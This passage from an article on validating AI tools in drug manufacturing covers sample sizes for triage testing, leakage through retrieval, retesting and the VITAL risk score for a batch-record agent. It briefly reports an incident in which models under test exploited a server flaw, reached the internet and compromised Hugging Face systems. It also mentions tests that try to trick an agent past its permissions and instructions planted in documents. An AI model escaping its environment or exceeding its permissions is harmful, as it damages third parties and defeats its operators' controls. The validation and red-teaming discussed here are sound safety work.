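It therefore needs 299 serious reports and no misses. At ten serious reports a month, the plant takes two and a half years to produce that many, so it will have to use stored reports or pool its reports with other companies'.

A test that allows no misses also fails many good systems. The manufacturer can allow one or two if it decides so in advance and collects more reports:

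| Misses allowed | Serious reports needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A system whose miss rate is half the limit would still fail the 299-report test almost four times in five, so the manufacturer will be tempted to add reports after a single miss and switch to the 473-report rule. That would give a system with a true miss rate of 1% a second chance to pass, raising its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

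The calculation rests on several assumptions.

The reports must be independent. If one blocked drain led to five reports, they count for little more than one. A standard correction divides the number of reports by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of reports per incident and *r* is how strongly results within an incident agree, from 0 to 1. With *k* = 5 and *r* = 0.3, the 299 reports count as about 136 independent reports, and a perfect score rules out only miss rates above 2.2%. Running each report five times doesn't add to the count, but it shows whether the answers are stable.

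The reports must also resemble those the assistant will handle. To claim a rate under 1% for English reports and separately for Danish ones, the company needs 299 of each. PIC/S would want the company to verify the correct answers, for example by having several experts work independently. Otherwise, the assistant could pass by making the same mistakes as a single expert.

The test reports must be ones that nobody used to build the system, and this rule is easy to break with retrieval. The triage assistant searches past reports and their final risk classes, so if a test report is still in that collection, the assistant can look up the answer. The manufacturer has to remove every test report from the collection, along with any other reports of the same incident.

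The plan must define a miss before anyone runs the test. If the assistant may answer "unsure", the reports that get that answer go to a person and don't count as misses. An assistant that always answered "unsure" would then pass, so the plan must also limit how often it may give that answer, perhaps to 15% of reports.

Finally, the count applies to one version of the whole system. When the developer replaces the model, the manufacturer's 299 successes don't carry over to the new version. The supplier in ISPE's article updates its risk table for every software version, but it reviews only the modules that have changed and those the changes affect. That shortcut doesn't work for a language model, so the manufacturer has to run all 299 reports again. Draft Annex 22 would let a company skip a retest only with full justification.

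The manufacturer can test the new version on the same 299 reports if nobody has adjusted anything in response to them. Suppose the new version misses one, and the manufacturer adds a sentence to the prompt to fix it. That report is then development data, and the others have influenced the system too, because the manufacturer would have changed the prompt differently if the system had missed a different report. The manufacturer should run the final test on reports it has held back. PIC/S would also have it record how many times it has used each set of test data, which makes repeated attempts visible. A system that misses 1% of serious reports has a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, each on a fresh set.

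Testing the specialist can reduce the number of real reports the plant needs. Suppose the claim is that the assistant and the specialist together let through fewer than 1% of serious reports. The manufacturer can support it by showing that the assistant misses under 5% and that the specialist catches over 80% of those misses, since 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. At 95% confidence, that takes 59 serious reports with no misses by the assistant (0.95^59 = 0.049) and 14 planted errors, all caught by the specialist (0.8^14 = 0.044). If the combined rate were above 1%, at least one of them would have to be worse than claimed, so the chance of passing both tests would be at most 5%.

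Every reviewer needs a separate test, so six reviewers would have to catch 84 planted errors between them. The manufacturer can write those errors itself, whereas it has to wait for serious faults to happen. This saves time only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the assistant's own, which the packaging-site case suggests is difficult to arrange.

### The batch agent and VITAL

GAMP's three-point scales give the triage assistant and the batch agent the same priority, although only the batch agent can act before anyone has checked its output. *VITAL* has a finer scale, but it covers clinical development, so applying it to manufacturing is an extrapolation. Its authors work mainly at AstraZeneca, the chip company Nvidia, and IQVIA, which runs clinical trials for drug companies.

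Burugupalli and colleagues rate risk on four dimensions: autonomy, reversibility, transparency and impact on patients. Autonomy comes first, on a ladder of ten levels.

| Level | What the system does | Use at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieves information | |
| 2 | Summarises or formats it | Summariser, training writer |
| 3 | Points out patterns without ranking them | |
| 4 | Scores or classifies by fixed rules | |
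| 5 | Recommends, and a person decides | |
| 6 | Recommends, adapting to context | Triage assistant |
| 7 | Carries out pre-approved actions | Batch agent |
| 8 | Plans and acts to reach a goal | |
| 9 | Trades off competing goals | |
| 10 | Learns and changes its own decision rules | |

The level, *A*, is then multiplied by a factor for each of the other dimensions:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

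The factors for reversibility and transparency are 1, 1.25 or 1.5, with higher values for actions that are hard to undo or explain. The factor for patient impact is 1 for none, 1.25 for indirect impact, 1.5 if the system could affect who is eligible for a trial, and 3 for direct care or safety-critical action. A score below 5 is low risk, 5 to 10 moderate, 10 to 20 high, 20 to 35 very high, and anything above that critical.

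For the batch agent, staff can correct a wrong entry until the company releases the batch, and the logs explain part of what the agent did, so both of those factors are 1.25. A false entry could let a contaminated batch through, so the patient factor is 3:

7 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 3 = 32.8

That score is rated very high, but a separate rule makes any system critical if it has a patient factor of 3 and acts at level 7 or above. On the same three factors, the triage assistant scores 28.1, which is also very high. The training writer scores about 3. The manufacturer has retrained it, but the formula does not include modification. *VITAL* sets these scores before counting any human review, which it treats as a control that needs its own test, whereas GAMP's detectability score includes the reviewer from the start.

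The autonomy level should reflect what an agent could plausibly do if a control failed, not just what its instructions allow. If the batch agent's account can also change recipes, the level should account for that, even if the system prompt forbids it. Burugupalli and colleagues point to an incident at OpenAI in which models under test exploited an unknown flaw in an internal server, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The manufacturer should therefore withhold permission to change recipes from the account, rather than rely on the system prompt.

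Draft Annex 11 has rules relevant to the batch agent, though PIC/S wrote them with human users in mind. Every user needs a personal account with only the access the job requires. If the batch agent used an operator's login, the record would name a person who had not made the entry. The draft also calls for an audit trail of all "manual user interactions", which might not cover entries that software makes through a programming interface. The manufacturer should log these entries anyway, with the old value, the new value, the source of the figure and the model version.

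*VITAL* tests the whole sequence of steps as well as the result. Suppose the batch agent records a tank's temperature correctly as 72 °C, but took the reading from the wrong tank, which happened to be at the same temperature. A check of the final record would pass the entry, and the next one could be wrong. A tester who follows the sequence would see which sensor the agent read. Checking the steps matters more in long sequences. If each of 20 steps is right 99.5% of the time, about one run in ten contains an error.

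The tests cover planning, tool use, retrieval, handovers between agents, and interaction with people. The tester repeats runs, gives the agent incomplete or conflicting data, makes tools fail, and tries to trick the agent into exceeding its permissions. The tester also checks what the reviewer can see, because a reviewer who receives only the finished record can't tell that the agent skipped a source. In the 299-case calculation, each case is now a complete run. A perfect score would support a claim about ordinary batches like those tested, but not about a sensor fault nobody simulated or an attacker who plants instructions in a document.

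The evidence for *VITAL* is thin so far. Burugupalli and colleagues based it on 113 publications, a comparison of existing standards and interviews with 18 experts. Only five of the publications dealt with limits on autonomy and points where a person must give approval. The team applied the framework to four uses in clinical development, including two real AstraZeneca systems described only in outline. They name failures that a plausible final answer could hide, but don't report how many of these the method catches or misses.

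They acknowledge that they chose the multipliers for illustration. When they tried a narrower range of values, three of the four uses dropped a category, although the highest- and lowest-ranked uses stayed the same. The batch agent's category is just as sensitive to the assessor's judgement. If an assessor called its effect on patients indirect, its score would be 13.7 and it would fall from critical to high. The formula also assumes that the four dimensions are independent, but a lack of transparency probably matters more when an action is hard to undo.

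A trial of 12 to 18 months should help. AstraZeneca and IQVIA plan to apply the framework to three to five systems and check whether independent assessors choose the same category, how long a decision takes and what share of known failures the tests find. The researchers also propose changing the model, documents or permissions without telling assessors which changes should matter, to see whether the amount of validation required rises or falls when it should.

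The plant can make the batch agent safer before those results arrive. For routine transfers of critical data, PIC/S prefers a validated interface between two systems to copying by hand. Conventional software can transfer the temperature from the sensor to the record, while the model only drafts the comment explaining an unusual value. An operator then edits and signs the comment. The agent would lose its write access and drop to level 5 or below. The European draft might still exclude it, because the comment is part of the batch record.
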